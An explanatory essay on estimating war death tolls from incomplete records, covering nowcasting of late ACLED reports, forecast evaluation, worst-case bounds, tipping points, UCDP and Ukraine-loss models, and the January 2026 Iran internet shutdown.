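Governments can also erase such traces. Mediazona's *How many Russian soldiers died in the war with Ukraine* (2026) reports that claims to declare people missing or dead disappeared from court websites in 50 regions in late December 2025, and that another 10,000 records disappeared by the end of January. A program that counted claims on those websites would have found far fewer of them while soldiers were still going missing.

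A far better check came in November 2026, when hackers gave journalists nearly 11.7 million anonymous death records leaked from Russia's statistics agency. The Moscow Times' *New Analysis of Rosstat Leak Puts Russian Military Death Toll at 490K* (2026) explains that Meduza and Mediazona identified military deaths by where and how people had died and whether the record indicated military service. They found at least 490,000 by the end of September. The hackers counted about 450,000, even though they included some civilians, which shows that the total depends on how deaths are classified as well as the dates covered.

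The named list therefore contained about 58% of the registered deaths. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) found that the earlier inheritance estimates were largely accurate, or too low for missing soldiers, so the worry that 90,000 was too high seems misplaced. The leaked registry omits soldiers whose deaths have not yet been registered. The two outlets estimate about 700,000 deaths with these soldiers included, which would mean that roughly 30% of the dead were still missing from the state's records.

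## Correcting for late reports

Some missing records are only late, like those of the Russian soldiers whose deaths officials had yet to register. Conflict datasets have a similar backlog. A reporting delay is the time between an event and its first appearance in the record. Recent events have had the least time to appear, so the most recent counts in a series are usually too low.

Razakason and colleagues measured late reporting by downloading ACLED's data for Africa repeatedly and comparing the copies. On 30 June 2024, the dataset held 445 events for the week beginning 17 June, and by 24 December it held 870. An analyst who treated the 445 as complete would have missed almost half the events recorded by December. Even 870 may be too low, since ACLED sometimes adds events years later. In January 2025, it added nearly 4,500 events in South Sudan, going back to December 2020, from a single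 new source.

### Nowcasting step by step

Nowcasting estimates the present total from an incomplete recent count and the known pattern of late reports. Epidemiologists were using such methods on AIDS cases by 1989 and applied them widely during the COVID-19 pandemic.

An analyst who wants to do the same for a conflict has to save a dated copy of the dataset every week, because a single download doesn't show when each event first entered the dataset. Each ACLED record has a timestamp, but it changes whenever staff edit the record.

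The analyst uses the saved copies to tabulate how many events from each week had entered the dataset one week later, two weeks later and so on. The figures below are invented, and no reports arrive after the fourth week.

| Week of the events | In the data 1 week later | 2 weeks later | 3 weeks later | 4 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 54 | 76 | 90 | 100 |
| Week 2 | 38 | 62 | 74 | 80 |
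| Week 3 | 58 | 87 | 106 | 120 |
| Week 4 | 44 | 69 | 81 | |
| Week 5 | 45 | 66 | | |
| Week 6 | 48 | | | |

Weeks 1 to 3 are complete, with 300 events in total. Of these, 150 had been entered after one week, 225 after two and 270 after three. The share normally entered by a given delay, $F$, is therefore 0.5 after one week, 0.75 after two and 0.9 after three. Dividing each unfinished count by its $F$ gives 81 ÷ 0.9 = 90 events for week 4, 66 ÷ 0.75 = 88 for week 5 and 48 ÷ 0.5 = 96 for week 6. The corrected counts drop from 120 in week 3 to 90 in week 4 and then stay about level, while the raw counts keep falling to 48 in week 6, as if the war were winding down.

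If each event has an even chance of entering within a week, independently of the others, the 95% interval around the estimate of 96 runs from about 77 to 115. The true uncertainty is larger because events often enter in batches, as when one partner sends a month of records at once. The analyst can measure it by nowcasting every past week from only the copies saved by then and comparing each estimate with the eventual count. If 95% of the eventual counts were within 30% of their estimates, a reasonable interval for week 6 is 67 to 125.

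It is easy to overestimate $F$ by including the newest weeks, which can contain only events that entered quickly. Across all six weeks, 287 of the 495 events in the dataset entered within a week, which gives 58% instead of 50%. Using 58% would lower the estimate for week 6 from 96 to 83.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* may have a mild form of this problem. The 2026 study nowcasted incident counts from a database of AI incidents so that late reports wouldn't create an artificial drop in late 2025. Half the incidents since 2021 had entered the database within a day of happening, and 97.7% within four months, so there was little to correct. But those shares cover only incidents found so far. Many incidents from before 2019 entered years late, and if some recent ones do too, 97.7% is too high.

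Deaths need a separate table. If deadlier events enter the dataset sooner, it may hold 60% of a week's deaths but only 50% of that week's events. Dividing the deaths by 0.5 would then overestimate the toll by 20%. The table should also include later changes to the tolls of events already in the dataset, which can raise or lower the estimate.

### How long ACLED's reports take

Razakason and colleagues downloaded ACLED's data every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and recorded when each new event first appeared. The data covered about 52,800 events in 50 African countries. More than half entered the database within two weeks and about 84% within 20 weeks, but only about 90% within 100 weeks.

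They analysed the delays with a survival model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It estimates the chance that an event enters the dataset in a given week if it hasn't already. An event that entered in its fourth week counts as three weeks of "not yet" and one of "entered". One that took more than 20 weeks counts as 20 weeks of "not yet", so the slowest events still affect the result.

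Events with more deaths entered the dataset faster, as did events in countries with less government censorship. Protests were the quickest type, while battles and attacks on civilians were among the slowest. Data for the newest weeks are therefore distorted as well as incomplete. Suppose a country had 100 protests and 100 attacks on civilians last week, but the dataset so far holds only 70 of the protests and 40 of the attacks. A language model asked to summarise the week would put protests at 64% of events, when the true share was half.

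The political system had a moderate effect. If an event in a closed autocracy (no real multiparty elections) has a 40% chance of entering the data in a given week, the model estimates that a comparable event would have a 46% chance in a democracy and a 34% chance in an electoral autocracy (multiparty elections that are neither free nor fair).

Closed autocracies had shorter reporting delays than electoral ones, which is odd. Delays were also shorter in countries where journalists censor themselves more, and Razakason and colleagues suggest that sensitive stories there never come out, instead of coming out late. Their data include only events that were eventually reported, so a country that suppresses its slowest stories would seem to report quickly, and a short average delay isn't evidence of a complete record. Such suppression could also explain the result for closed autocracies, though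 the study can't test this.

Countries also differed in ways that a single $F$ would hide. In Sudan, many events entered in the first five weeks, few in the next ten, and then more again. In Cameroon, the chance of entering peaked at around 13 weeks for most types of event. An $F$ estimated from Africa as a whole would probably be too high for Cameroon, which would make the nowcast there too low.

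Razakason and colleagues describe the delays but don't offer a correction. They removed the largest batches of old records, including 3,901 events from South Sudan that were added on a single day, and they consider delays negligible once the reporting window has closed. That is reasonable for routine reports, but the batches matter to anyone using the totals. In June 2025, ACLED added 13,802 events and at least 24,000 deaths to its Ukraine data, going back to February 2022, and a table of normal delays would not have predicted these additions.

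### When reports stop arriving on schedule

Dividing by $F$ assumes that reports are arriving at their usual speed. Suppose a dataset holds 200 events from last week, and half of a week's events normally enter by this point. The nowcast is 400, with an interval of about 360 to 440 if events enter independently. But if the government shut down the internet that week and only a fifth of the events have entered so far, the true figure is 200 ÷ 0.2 = 1,000. The interval excludes this figure because it is based on weeks when the network was up.

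Later copies may not reveal the mistake for some time. At the usual speed, another 100 events should enter in the following week. If only 20 do, the analyst might conclude that 400 was too high, even though the reports are delayed because the network is still down. The value of $F$ from earlier shutdowns in the same country is a better guide, if the analyst saved copies then. It can still mislead if the new shutdown is longer or stricter.

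Losing a source can do similar damage without a blackout. In June 2025, ACLED lost a partner that had contributed about 65% of its events in Benin. If ACLED had been recording 100 events a month there, half of them within two weeks, and the violence continued unchanged, it would now record only about 35 a month, 17 or 18 of them within two weeks. The nowcast would be about 35, which correctly predicts ACLED's eventual count but is only about a third of what that count would have been before the loss.

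Nowcasting never recovers events that no one will report, because such events are missing from every saved copy. If $N$ events happened and $d$ is the reporting probability, then

$$\text{events in the record now} = N \times d \times F$$

Dividing by $F$ gives $N \times d$, the count that will eventually be recorded. In district B, only 40 of the 200 deaths were ever recorded, so a perfect nowcast would have been 40. Estimating the true total $N$ also requires an estimate of $d$ from outside the record.

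### Forecasting from unfinished counts

Most forecasting models learn from old months, which have nearly complete counts, and then forecast from the latest month, which has an incomplete one. In the six-week table, weeks 3 to 6 hold 315 events, but the corrected total is 394. A model trained to expect next month to resemble this one would forecast a fifth too few events. A language model given the raw counts would probably describe a decline and might look for an explanation, such as a ceasefire.

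ACLED's CAST tool forecasts battles, explosions and attacks on civilians for the next six four-week periods. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the latest period of data CAST uses ends on the most recent Friday in the data, and the published steps include no correction for late reports. CAST bases its high and low scenarios on the errors of simulated past forecasts. If those simulations use today's counts for past periods instead of the counts available at the time, they leave out the errors that incomplete counts cause, and the scenarios will be too close together.

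Late reports can also delay an alert from OCHA's service, which counts only the deaths that ACLED has recorded so far.

Testing a forecaster on old data has the opposite problem, because the data are more complete than they were at the time. In 2026, Aygün and colleagues reported in *Nature* that Google's ERA, an AI system that writes forecasting software, had an average error score 11% lower than the CDC ensemble's on COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024/25 season. The ensemble combines forecasts that research teams submitted live, but ERA's test used figures that hospitals had since corrected.

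*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) splits the comparison by how much the latest figure available to the live forecasters later changed. Where it changed by more than a quarter, ERA's score was 31% better. Where it changed by 1% or less, the two were equal. In between, ERA was 5% to 10% better, with no steady trend. Nine of the 1,430 forecasts, each for one state and week, accounted for a fifth of the total advantage. Bracher and Funk attribute nearly all of the 11% to the revised data. ERA may still be a good forecaster, since a later version competed live in 2025/26 and ranked first for all three diseases.

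Anyone who tests a conflict model on ACLED's current file repeats the error. A live forecaster at the end of June 2024 had 445 events for the latest full week, while a model tested today would be given 870 for the same week. Testing on copies of the file saved at the time solves this for a statistical model, but it may not for a pretrained one. Ahmed (2026) points out in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* that a pretrained model's training data may already include the later figures.

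### Answers that change after scoring

Late reports can also make the first answer to a forecast question wrong. ForecastBench is a live benchmark that tests how well language models forecast future events. ACLED supplied 3,220 of the 4,375 database questions in the benchmark's original question bank (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *ForecastBench*). Each round takes equal numbers from each source, so ACLED's share of the scored questions is much smaller.

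*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) quotes a question about whether Sri Lanka would have more protests in the 30 days before a given date than its 30-day average over the 360 days before 9 November 2025. The earliest such date was 16 November, a week after forecasts were due.

Late reports push the first answer toward "no", because the 30-day count is mostly new data and the average is mostly old. Suppose a country normally has 100 battles every 30 days and has just had 110. If the dataset holds 80% of those battles, the count is 88, while the average is about 99. The answer is "no", although battles rose by 10%. With 80% coverage, any rise of less than about 25% would get a "no" at first. The effect is probably smaller for protests, which enter the dataset quickly.

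ForecastBench handles late reports better than a benchmark that fixes its answers once, because it scores forecasts every night and keeps updating the answers to database questions from the latest data (Karger et al.). As the missing battles enter the database, the answer changes to "yes" and the scores change with it.

The early scores are still unreliable. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the benchmark waits 50 days before adding a new model to the main leaderboard, to collect enough predictions to judge it. By then, late reports have had 43 days to arrive for the one-week questions, but only 20 for the 30-day ones. Models also receive the current value of the figure they are forecasting, such as a recent event count, usually as it stood ten days before forecasts were due. If that count is too low because of late reports,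 a model that relies on it will lean toward "no". It will look accurate while the count used for scoring is also too low, and lose points when that count is corrected.

Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts and so competes with the models, notes in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term ones from databases. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record) on the preliminary leaderboard, which uses only database questions. By April, three of them had fallen below. Good Judgment attributes the drop to noise in a small sample. That is the likelier explanation, since ACLED is only one of five databases, but revised answers could have contributed.

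Other forecasting sites wait before checking the count. For a question about deaths in the Pakistani province of Balochistan in the year to 31 October 2025, Good Judgment Open would normally check no earlier than 17 November. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2023) asked how many battles and attacks on civilians ACLED would record in Venezuela in the year to 31 May 2024, and settled the question on 3 July. Late reports also distort a year's total less than a month's. If the count for the last four weeks is 20% too low, the total for a year of steady violence is only about 1.5% too low.

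Ahmed proposes forecasting two figures for each period: the first one published, and the one that is current a fixed time later, by default 180 days. The proposal concerns economic statistics, and Ahmed has so far tried it only on artificial data. It would suit questions about conflict, because an aid agency deciding where to send staff needs the later figure, while someone predicting whether an alert will go out needs the first.

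Neither waiting nor updating helps when a source is permanently lost. Suppose a benchmark had asked whether violence in Benin in July 2025 would exceed its average for the previous 360 days. With 65% of the usual reports missing, violence would have had to reach nearly three times that average for the answer to be "yes". A smaller increase would have produced a wrong "no", which later updates wouldn't correct unless ACLED found another source for that month.

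## Ranges and sensitivity tests when the gap cannot be estimated

ACLED's data can't show how much violence in Benin the organization has missed since it lost its partner there. Without a survey or a second list, an analyst can't estimate the size of such a gap, but can still work out how much the missing data could change the answer.

### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed a method that assigns the missing cases the lowest possible values, then the highest. Suppose interviewers pick 1,000 households at random and ask each whether anyone in it has been killed. Only 700 answer, and 70 of those report a death. If none of the other 300 households lost anyone, the share with a death is 70 in 1,000, or 7%. If all 300 did, it is 370 in 1,000, or 37%. The true share among the 1,000 lies between 7% and 37%, regardless of why the 300 did not answer.

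Let $r$ be the share of households that answer, $p$ the share of those that report a death, and $q$ the unknown share with a death among the households that don't answer. Then

$$\text{true share} = r \times p + (1-r) \times q$$

Because $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the range is always $1-r$ wide, here 30 percentage points. An analyst who reports 10%, the rate among the households that answered, has assumed that $q$ equals $p$.

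A larger sample with the same proportion of refusals reduces only the sampling error, which with 1,000 households widens the range to about 5% to 40%. Going back to the households that didn't answer narrows the range much more. If interviewers choose 60 of the 300 at random, reach 40 of them, and hear of a death in 12, the share with a death among the 60 is between 12/60 and 32/60, or 20% and 53%. With these values of $q$, the formula gives 13% to 23% for the whole sample. The 60 visits cut the width of the range from 30 points to 10, though their small number adds some sampling error.

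The bounds cover only the households that interviewers set out to visit. If the interviewers chose addresses from a pre-war register, the 300 can include homes where everyone died, and the upper bound allows for them. If they chose from currently occupied homes, the sample leaves out those families, and the true share could be above 37%.

An assumption can narrow the range. If the households that didn't answer fared no better than those that did, $q$ is at least 10%, so the true share lies between 10% and 37%. This assumption is reasonable if many of the 300 fled or were too frightened to talk. It would be wrong if bereaved families were especially keen to talk, perhaps because they hoped for compensation, and the lower bound would return to 7%.

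### Tipping points

An analyst can also start from the conclusion and ask what the missing cases would have to look like to change it. Suppose an aid agency will open a support programme if more than 200 of the 1,000 households (20%) have lost someone. The interviewers already know of 70, so more than 130 of the other 300 must have lost someone for the programme to open. The tipping point is therefore about 43% of those 300 households.

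The rate among the 300 missing households would have to be 43%, over four times the 10% found among those that answered. That is hard to believe if the 300 were at work when the interviewers called, but quite possible if most of them lived in the quarter that the army shelled. Calculating the 43% requires no assumption about the missing households, but judging whether it is plausible requires knowing something about them.

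Tipping points are also useful when there is no list of missing cases. If a dataset holds 60 deaths from a province last month, the worst-case bounds run from 60 to the province's whole population, which is too wide a range to be useful. But an agency that acts when 100 people have died needs only to decide whether the reporting probability is below 60%. It almost certainly is if most of the killings were shootings at night, like the ones in the earlier example, of which only one in eleven reached the dataset. If the analyst is confident that the reporting probability is between 20% and 50%, the toll is between 120 and 300, and the agency should act anywhere in that range.

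### Missing answers in an AI evaluation

Evaluations of language models also have missing cases when a model returns nothing. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tests whether the order of search results changes the answers of ten models. One question asked who had directed a fictional symposium in 2003. The first page of results showed a document naming the right person, a document naming the wrong person and an irrelevant document. Xiao and Yu gave each model 200 such questions twice, once with the wrong document above the right one and once with the two swapped.

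Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 40 of the 200 questions when the wrong document came first and to 34 when the right one did. Among the 135 questions it answered in both orders, it gave the wrong name 9.6 percentage points more often when the wrong document came first (95% interval 2.7 to 16.7). From those figures alone, most readers would conclude that the effect was real.

Xiao and Yu then filled in the empty replies in the most extreme ways. Each reply is one answer in 200 and can move the effect by half a point, so the 74 empty replies leave a range 37 points wide, from −8.5 to +28.5. Because the range includes negative values, the order of the results might even have had the opposite effect. Haiku 4.5 had only three empty replies, and its range was 20.0 to 21.5. In the nine models other than Fable 5, the effect remained statistically detectable even when the empty replies were filled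 in the least favourable way.

A tipping-point test finds how unusual the missing replies would have to be to erase an effect. The published rates imply that Fable 5 gave the wrong name in 45 of its 160 usable replies (28%) when the wrong document came first, and in 28 of 166 (17%) when the right one did. If the 40 empty replies in the first group would also have been wrong 28% of the time, then about 28 of the 34 empty replies in the second group (83%) would have to have been wrong for the effect to disappear. So the order of results probably did affect Fable 5, although the worst-case range can't rule out the opposite.

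However, the empty replies weren't a random sample. In another test, Xiao and Yu asked the same questions with and without a wrong answer suggested by the user. Fable 5 gave empty replies to 31 of 200 questions with the suggestion and 63 of 200 without it. The suggestion's possible effect on accuracy ranged from a 30-point gain to a 17-point loss, and Xiao and Yu left the model out of their conclusions for that test.

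### Asking the people who code the data

Analysts of war deaths often need a range that is narrower than the worst-case range but still allows for error in the recorded toll. UCDP gives low, best and high estimates for each event, but these aren't a confidence interval, and for 76% of events UCDP had only one trusted figure and entered it as all three. Vesco and colleagues, whose team included UCDP staff, therefore asked the people who code the events how far off they thought the recorded tolls were.

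Fifteen coders, most of the UCDP team, attended a workshop to discuss the sources of error and try out the questions. Most had between two and five years of experience. In May and June 2023, 13 coders completed the questionnaire alone to avoid influencing one another. It listed 19 possible recorded death tolls, from 0 to 100,000, and asked how likely the true toll was to fall in each of several intervals. Coders answered for countries with good and bad information, and for each of UCDP's three types of violence. For a recorded toll of 13, one coder's answers gave a 64% chance that the true toll was exactly 13, a 19% chance that it was 14 to 24, and a 12% chance that it was 4 to 12.

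The coders could draw on knowledge that users of the dataset lack. They often know of further deaths that they can't enter because the evidence doesn't meet UCDP's rules. They also know that UCDP enters 3 when a news report mentions "many" deaths, and that a recorded 24 often stands for "dozens". They think journalists sometimes use "dozens" too freely.

Vesco and colleagues next looked for a formula that would reproduce these answers and extend them to tolls that weren't in the questionnaire. The best one has two parts. With probability $w$, the true toll equals the recorded toll $y$. Otherwise it comes from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, whose position $\mu$ and width $\beta$ depend on $y$:

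$$\ln(\mu+1) = 0.592 + 0.933\,\ln(y+1), \qquad \ln\beta = -0.307 + 0.831\,\ln(y+1)$$

For a record of 100 deaths, $\mu$ is 133, $\beta$ is 34 and $w$ is 42%. The average of a Gumbel distribution is $\mu + 0.577\beta$, which is 153 here. The average plausible toll is therefore 0.42 × 100 + 0.58 × 153, or about 131. The table applies the same steps to other tolls. The full formula has extra terms for a few numbers with a special meaning, such as 24.

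| Recorded deaths in one event | Average plausible toll | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1–6 |
| 10 | 15 | 10–33 |
| 100 | 131 | 94–240 |
| 23,000 | 23,000 | 17,600–31,200 |
| 60,000 | 57,000 | 44,000–74,000 |

The coders therefore believe that small tolls are too low by half or more and that the very largest may be slightly too high. To estimate a country's total, Vesco and colleagues drew a random toll for each event, added up the tolls, and repeated this 1,000 times. For fighting in Syria from 2020 to 2022, which consisted mostly of small events, the estimate was almost 60% above the recorded total. For Ethiopia, where one event accounted for 75,340 deaths, the estimate was close to the recorded total, with a 10% chance that the record was at least 10,000 deaths too low and the same chance that it was at least 10,000 too high.

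Vesco and four colleagues later applied the model to Sudan in 2025 and reported on allAfrica that the toll could be as high as 100,000, compared with about 70,000 in UCDP's records and 19,000 in ACLED's. The 100,000 is the high end of a range, so it would be wrong to report it as the estimated toll. It would also be wrong to treat 70,000 as a minimum, because the 2024 formula allows for overcounts as well as undercounts when a record is as large as the 60,000 deaths in El-Fasher.

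### What the coders can't know

One objection is that UCDP's coders read the same reports that produced the dataset, so they miss the same events. Vesco and colleagues accept much of this. Their model covers the error in events that somebody reported, and they write that coders have no knowledge of deaths in events that nobody reported. In the example of the man shot at night, the model can correct the count when a report reaches UCDP, but not for the ten in eleven such killings that never get into the dataset. The range for Sudan therefore leaves out any massacre that nobody reported, and the true toll could be above 100,000.

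Agreement among the coders doesn't remove this problem. Vesco and colleagues tested the formula by leaving out one coder at a time and checking how well it predicted that person's answers. This measures only whether the formula captures what UCDP coders believe. One could test whether those beliefs are right by applying the formula to UCDP's records for a war with a nearly complete list of the dead, such as Kosovo.

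The totals may also look more certain than they are. Suppose a war consists of 1,000 events with ten recorded deaths each. If the errors in the events are independent, they nearly cancel, and the formula gives a total of 14,600 to 15,400. If all the errors go the same way, because the same few news agencies covered every event, the range is 9,800 to 32,500. Vesco and colleagues attribute the narrow range for Syria to its good information, but the version of the model they chose for general use does not account for how good a country's information is, so ten recorded deaths get the same range in Syria as in Ethiopia. The narrow range for Syria must come mainly from adding up many small events.

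The difficulty is different for El-Fasher because the questionnaire asked about records of 10,000 and 100,000 deaths but nothing in between, and coders rarely see events of either size. A general view of how far off large records tend to be is also little help in judging whether the Yale estimate that UCDP adopted was right.

Coders may also share habits that the survey couldn't reveal. *The uncounted dead* (2025) argues, using evidence from Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, that UCDP's data favour states because coders classify civilians killed by governments as battle-related or incidental deaths instead of victims of deliberate attacks. If so, the total might be accurate while the government's share of attacks on civilians is too low. The model wouldn't correct this because it takes the type of violence as given.

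Even so, the ranges are better than treating every recorded toll as exact, and anyone can apply them because Vesco and colleagues published software that works with future releases of the UCDP data. The ranges are best read as the uncertainty in the reported part of a war.

### When the sources contradict each other

In September 2022, Russia's defence minister announced that 5,937 Russian soldiers had died in Ukraine. In the same week, Ukraine's defence ministry put the number at 55,510. *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases* (Radford, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used such disagreements to estimate both the losses and each source's bias.

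One study uses 4,609 claims about deaths, injuries and destroyed equipment in the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 3,858 of them from Ukrainian sources and 247 from Russian ones. The rest came from the United Nations, the US and UK governments, open-source investigators and others. The study's model treats each claim as the true loss multiplied by a bias factor for that source, plus random error. A source that reports half the true number has a factor of 0.5, and an unbiased one has a factor of 1. The model estimates the factor separately for each type of loss and each side. It also allows losses of different types to rise and fall together, so reports of destroyed vehicles can help fill gaps in reports of deaths.

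| Military deaths to 23 February 2023 | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated deaths | 76,687 | 17,223 |
| 95% interval | 38,670–139,772 | 6,219–39,105 |
| Deaths claimed by Russian sources for each estimated death | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| Deaths claimed by Ukrainian sources for each estimated death | nearly 2 | no clear bias |

Each side probably overstated the other's losses. The evidence of overstatement is stronger for Russia's claims, because the interval for Ukraine's factor runs from 1.0 to 3.4, and 1.0 would mean no bias. A factor above 1 doesn't prove that anyone lied, since armies can honestly overestimate the damage they do.

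Disagreements between sources show how biased they are relative to one another, but they can't reveal an error that all of them share. If every source had missed the same half of the dead, the claims would look the same as they do now, but the true toll would be twice as high. To deal with this, Radford and colleagues assume that each source is unbiased unless the data suggest otherwise, which places the truth somewhere in the middle of the claims. Because the biases are multipliers, the middle of 5,937 and 55,510 is about 18,000, three times the first figure and a third of the second. With all the other claims included, the model's estimate for that week was 31,532. If both governments had reasons to understate Russian deaths, the middle would be too low.

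The same assumption would work badly for a massacre during a blackout if most of the available claims came from the government and outlets that repeat it, because the middle of the claims would then be close to the official figure.

### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ mainly in what an analyst has to believe before using them.

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
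| Worst-case bounds | The number of missing cases | Every case that matters is in the known or missing group |
| Tipping point | A conclusion to test | Nothing at first, but the analyst must judge how plausible the tipping point is |
| UCDP model | A recorded toll for each event | Coders are right about typical errors |
| Ukraine loss model | Many claims from rival sources | The sources' errors centre on the truth |

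The list methods described earlier also depend on an untestable assumption, that people on no list resemble people who are on some. Worst-case bounds assume the least and usually give the widest range. An analyst can therefore start with them, add one assumption at a time, and report the range at each step, as in the example above, where the range narrowed from 7–37% to 10–37%. Readers who reject an assumption can use the range reported before it was added.

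A wide range is enough when every value in it leads to the same decision. *War-time mortality in Sudan* estimated that violence killed 26,024 people in Khartoum State between April 2023 and June 2024, with an interval from 12,571 to 58,704. The top is almost five times the bottom, but an agency that would send surgical teams for 10,000 deaths doesn't need a better estimate to decide. Similarly, Radford and colleagues estimated that between 1.6 and 14.5 Russian soldiers had died for every Ukrainian one, so Russia had very probably lost more under their model's assumptions.

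Wide ranges can also show which of two towns was hit harder. Suppose 950 of 1,000 households in a second town answer the survey and 380 report a death. The share there is between 38% and 43%, while the first town's was at most 37%. Because of sampling error, a gap of one point is too small to rely on. But if 450 households had reported a death, the second town's share would be at least 45%, and it would clearly have been hit harder even if the first town's share were 37%.

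If the second town's range were 12% to 30%, the bounds couldn't show which town had suffered more. An agency with money for only one programme would have to make an assumption about the missing households or find out more about them. Return visits could start in the first town. Its range is 30 points wide and the second's is 18, so the same number of visits would usually narrow the first one more.

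## A procedure for AI analysts, worked through on Iran in January 2026

Bounds and tipping points help only after somebody has noticed a gap, and a model that reads incident reports all day will often miss it. An analyst can give the model a fixed routine that makes it look:

1. Write down the scope of the question (which deaths, where, between which dates) and, separately, the scope of each source.
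2. Log what each source could see and when. Include sources that normally report and haven't.
3. Judge how the reporting probability changed over the period, and for which places and kinds of event. Without a number, "lower since Thursday, lowest in small towns" is still useful.
4. Treat each documented count as a minimum, after checking that it really is a count.
5. Correct for late reports if they are still arriving at their usual speed. Estimate the unrecorded part if there is a survey or a set of suitable lists. Otherwise give bounds or a tipping point.
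6. Name the assumption that moves the answer most, and say what evidence would change it.

If Step 1 shows that the source is complete for exactly what the question covers, as a full prison register is for prisoners' names, the answer is a plain "no". Continuing through the other steps then risks under-closure.

Experiments support some parts of the procedure, because models did better when they planned first and when the text stated each source's coverage in plain words. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on records of violence.

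### Two standards already in use

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets analytic standards for US intelligence agencies. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate information from assumptions. If an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst has to state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. This requirement is nearly the same as step 6. The directive also defines probability words, so "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%.

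ICD 203 lists knowledge gaps among the causes of uncertainty that analysts should explain, but it doesn't require them to estimate how probable a report would have been if the event had happened. An analyst could describe an excellent source accurately, rate it highly, and still mislead a minister about a place the source could no longer cover.

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which UN agencies and aid organisations use to rank hunger crises, deals with missing evidence more directly. A famine classification normally requires evidence that an area has passed three thresholds: 20% of households with an extreme lack of food, 30% of children acutely malnourished, and two deaths per 10,000 people each day. Deaths are often the hardest to measure in a war, so the rules allow the label "famine with reasonable evidence" when an area has clearly passed two thresholds and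 analysts judge from other evidence that it has probably passed the third. The IPC used this label for Gaza Governorate in August 2025, when the systems that record deaths had largely collapsed. Under separate rules, analysts can classify places that aid workers can hardly reach using less evidence than usual.

The IPC decides how much partial evidence is enough before anyone knows whom the answer will embarrass. Analysts of killings could do the same for a yes-or-no question such as "is this a mass killing?". This is harder for a death toll, because there is no threshold to pass.

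### 9 January, one day into the shutdown

Protests over prices began in Tehran's bazaar on 28 December 2025. They had spread to about 120 cities when the government cut the internet at 22:00 on 8 January. The next afternoon, the Norway-based organisation Iran Human Rights reported in *Internet Blackout Amid Growing Iran Protests* (2026) that at least 51 protesters had died in 11 provinces. Suppose an aid agency asks an AI analyst that evening how many protesters have died.

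The question covers the period up to the evening of 9 January, but the evidence stops earlier. Iran Human Rights counted only deaths it had verified directly or through two independent sources. It left out reports of dozens more in Tehran, Mashhad, Hamedan and the Karaj area, which it was still checking. The 51 deaths it counted are therefore probably almost all from before the shutdown.

The log for step 2 shows how little information was available. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), the shutdown covered mobile phones and landlines as well as the internet. A few people still had Starlink satellite terminals. *Country bulletin Iran* (2026), which the UK Home Office compiled for staff who decide asylum claims, cites the BBC as saying these were mostly in larger cities. Little news came out of the small towns, where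 many of the early deaths had happened. From noon on 9 January, Tasnim, a news agency tied to the Revolutionary Guard, had the only Telegram channel still publishing news from inside the country. A model that summarised new text that evening would have been reading mainly the government's account.

The reporting probability had therefore collapsed, especially in small towns. The shutdown was also evidence itself. Iran Human Rights noted that the last comparable shutdown, in November 2019, coincided with the killing of several hundred protesters. One precedent isn't enough to estimate a frequency for the odds rule, but an unannounced, near-total shutdown during spreading protests is very different from a shutdown for exams.

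Dividing 51 by the share of deaths usually reported early would have been useless, because reports had stopped arriving at their usual speed. There was no second list of names to compare with the first. *Time* reported 217 deaths that day from one anonymous doctor, which was a reason to worry but not a count to add to the 51. The analyst could still work out the tipping point, meaning how many unreported deaths would change the agency's decision. If the agency would act at 100 deaths, 49 more would be enough, and Iran Human Rights already had dozens under review.

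A good answer that evening would have been that at least 51 protesters had died, nearly all of them before the shutdown, that the number since then was unknown and very likely much higher, and that a lack of reports from a town was not evidence of calm there. Anyone who gave 51 as the current toll was assuming that the first night of the shutdown was like the nights before it, and the analyst should name that assumption. Hospital records or the first phone calls out could overturn it, and they did within days.

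Counts of protests could mislead in a similar way. Two US research groups, the Institute for the Study of War and the Critical Threats Project, listed 116 protests in their update of 9 January, then 60, 22, 14, 7 and, on 14 January, none. The protests did die down, as people said once outgoing international calls resumed on 13 January, although some travellers at the border with Iraqi Kurdistan described demonstrations continuing into that week. But on 11 January nobody could have known this from the counts alone. If there had still been 116 protests and the probability of each being reported had fallen to a fifth of its earlier level, the groups would have recorded about 23, close to the 22 they listed that day.

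### Early February, with figures from 3,000 to 36,500

Three weeks later the problem had changed from too few figures to too many.

| Source | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government, 21 January | 3,117 | All deaths it acknowledged, including security forces |
| Iranian government, 1 February | 2,986 | Names on its published list |
| Iran Human Rights, 14 January | 3,428 | Protesters only |
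| HRANA, by 3 February | 6,872 verified, 11,280 under investigation | Mainly protesters |
| Iran International, 2 February | 6,634 | Deaths compiled from families, witnesses and citizen journalists |
| Iran International, 25 January | 36,500 | Deaths on 8 and 9 January, from anonymous officials and leaked documents |

HRANA is the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency, and Iran International is a Persian-language broadcaster in London that opposes the Iranian government.

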